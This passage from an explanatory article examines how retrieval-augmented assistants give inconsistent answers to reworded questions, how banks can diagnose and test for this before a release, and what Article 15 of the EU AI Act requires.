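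Contradictions helped, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. The result may also depend on the particular questions, because the researchers used the three contradictions ChatGPT had happened to produce instead of inserting their own. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how often contradictions would lead people to reject correct ones.

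More importantly, these contradictions all occurred within a single response. When two bank customers word the same question differently and get different answers, each sees only one answer. A customer can notice the inconsistency only by asking more than once or comparing answers with someone else.

Links to sources are a fairer way to warn people. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of correct ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The links in this experiment led to real, mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one.

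A bank can also look for contradictions itself by having its software put several wordings of a customer's question to the system and pass the question to an employee if the answers contradict each other. This can catch some wrong answers before they reach the customer. It would miss errors that the system repeats for every wording, so staff still need to check answers against the bank's rules.

Disagreement between answers is sometimes useful information. When judges are split on a legal question, an assistant that always favors the same side may be more misleading than one whose answers vary. Telling every user that the law is unsettled and setting out both arguments would be better, and would also be consistent.

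### Who has to act on a diagnosis

Without a diagnosis, a bank's search supplier can blame the model and the model's supplier can blame the search. The tests with fixed documents and repeated runs narrow this down:

| Test result | Where to look first | Who can usually repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree once every wording gets the same documents | Embedding model, index, outdated pages | The team that maintains the index, or the search supplier |
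| Answers to different wordings disagree with the same documents, but repeats agree | Prompt, model | The team that writes the prompts, or the model's supplier |
| Repeats disagree with the same wording and documents | Temperature, batching, number format | The team or cloud provider that runs the model |

The table shows where to start, but it doesn't prove who is at fault, because the wording and the documents can jointly affect the answer. If a model writes the search queries, that model may also be the cause of a first-row result. The bank should keep the queries and the retrieved text for each failed test so that a supplier can rerun it.

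The company whose component causes inconsistent answers may not be the one that can fix them. The Con-RAG paper notes that many systems now use outside search services that the builder can't change or train. If a hospital using such a service found that retrieval caused most of its inconsistent answers, it might still have to switch suppliers, use a store of approved documents or choose a generator that depends less on the search results.

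### A test before each release

Suppose the bank wants to add 500 pages to its index. Before it does so, it tests the current release and the candidate in the same way:

1. Staff choose 200 questions, write a reference answer to each, and approve five paraphrases of each.
2. Each paraphrase goes through the whole system once, and staff mark the 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect.
3. The generator answers each paraphrase twice more from the documents retrieved for the original wording.
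4. A judge model compares the answers, and staff check a sample of its verdicts.

This takes 3,000 answers per release. The bank should set its limits before it sees the results, as Ning and Li did. They planned to confirm an effect only if excess churn in the text of the answers was at least 3 points and the lower confidence limits for both text and meaning were above zero.

Here are some invented results:

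| Measure | Current | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 1,000 | 910 | 920 |
| Questions correct on every wording, of 200 | 156 | 142 |
| Questions correct on only some wordings | 34 | 56 |
| Questions wrong on every wording | 10 | 2 |
| Agreement: same wording, same documents | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Agreement: different wordings, same documents | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Agreement: different wordings, own documents | 92.6% | 87.4% |

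The candidate gives ten more correct answers, so a team that looked only at accuracy would release it. But the number of questions it answers correctly in every wording, the strict score that *Same Question, Different Answers* uses, has fallen. Suppose 22 questions stopped meeting that standard and eight started to meet it. If the new pages made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

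In the three agreement rows, agreement between repeats and agreement with fixed documents haven't changed, but the propagation gap has grown from 2.4 to 7.6 points. The new pages have therefore made retrieval less consistent, and retraining the generator wouldn't fix that. Staff read the chunks retrieved for the 22 questions and find that most involve last year's fee schedule, which someone uploaded with the new pages. Some wordings retrieve the old schedule and others the current one.

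The bank should hold the release, remove the old schedule and run the test again. In the meantime, the current release will keep giving everyone wrong answers to eight questions that the candidate answers correctly on every wording. If the repair would take weeks, the bank has to compare the harm from each version's errors, because wrong opening hours for every customer may be more tolerable than a wrong fee for some.

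Five paraphrases are too few where one wrong answer could cause serious harm. If 5% of the ways users phrase a question lead to a wrong answer, five randomly chosen paraphrases have a 77% chance of missing the problem. For questions about drug doses or appeal deadlines, a team should test dozens of wordings, preferably from real users, or have the system return text that an expert has approved.

### What the EU AI Act requires

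Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This most naturally means that the system must not become less accurate or less robust over time. A system could meet that requirement by answering 90% of questions correctly every month, even if it got different questions right each time.

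The article also requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Giving two claimants different answers because they worded the same question differently arguably falls under this requirement. But the article doesn't mention paraphrases, repeated runs or fixed documents, and it sets no minimum level of agreement between answers. A provider could use a test like the one above as evidence of robustness, but passing it wouldn't by itself establish compliance.

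Article 15 of the Act does not require identical outputs either. *LLM Output Drift* claims that regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs, but a bank should ask its own supervisor before building a system around that claim. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, which helps an auditor trace an answer even when nobody can reproduce it.

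Many question-answering systems fall outside these rules. The high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding whether they are eligible for public benefits, and helping judges research and interpret the law. The rules also cover some medical devices. An assistant that only explains how to close a savings account probably isn't high-risk.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit and benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
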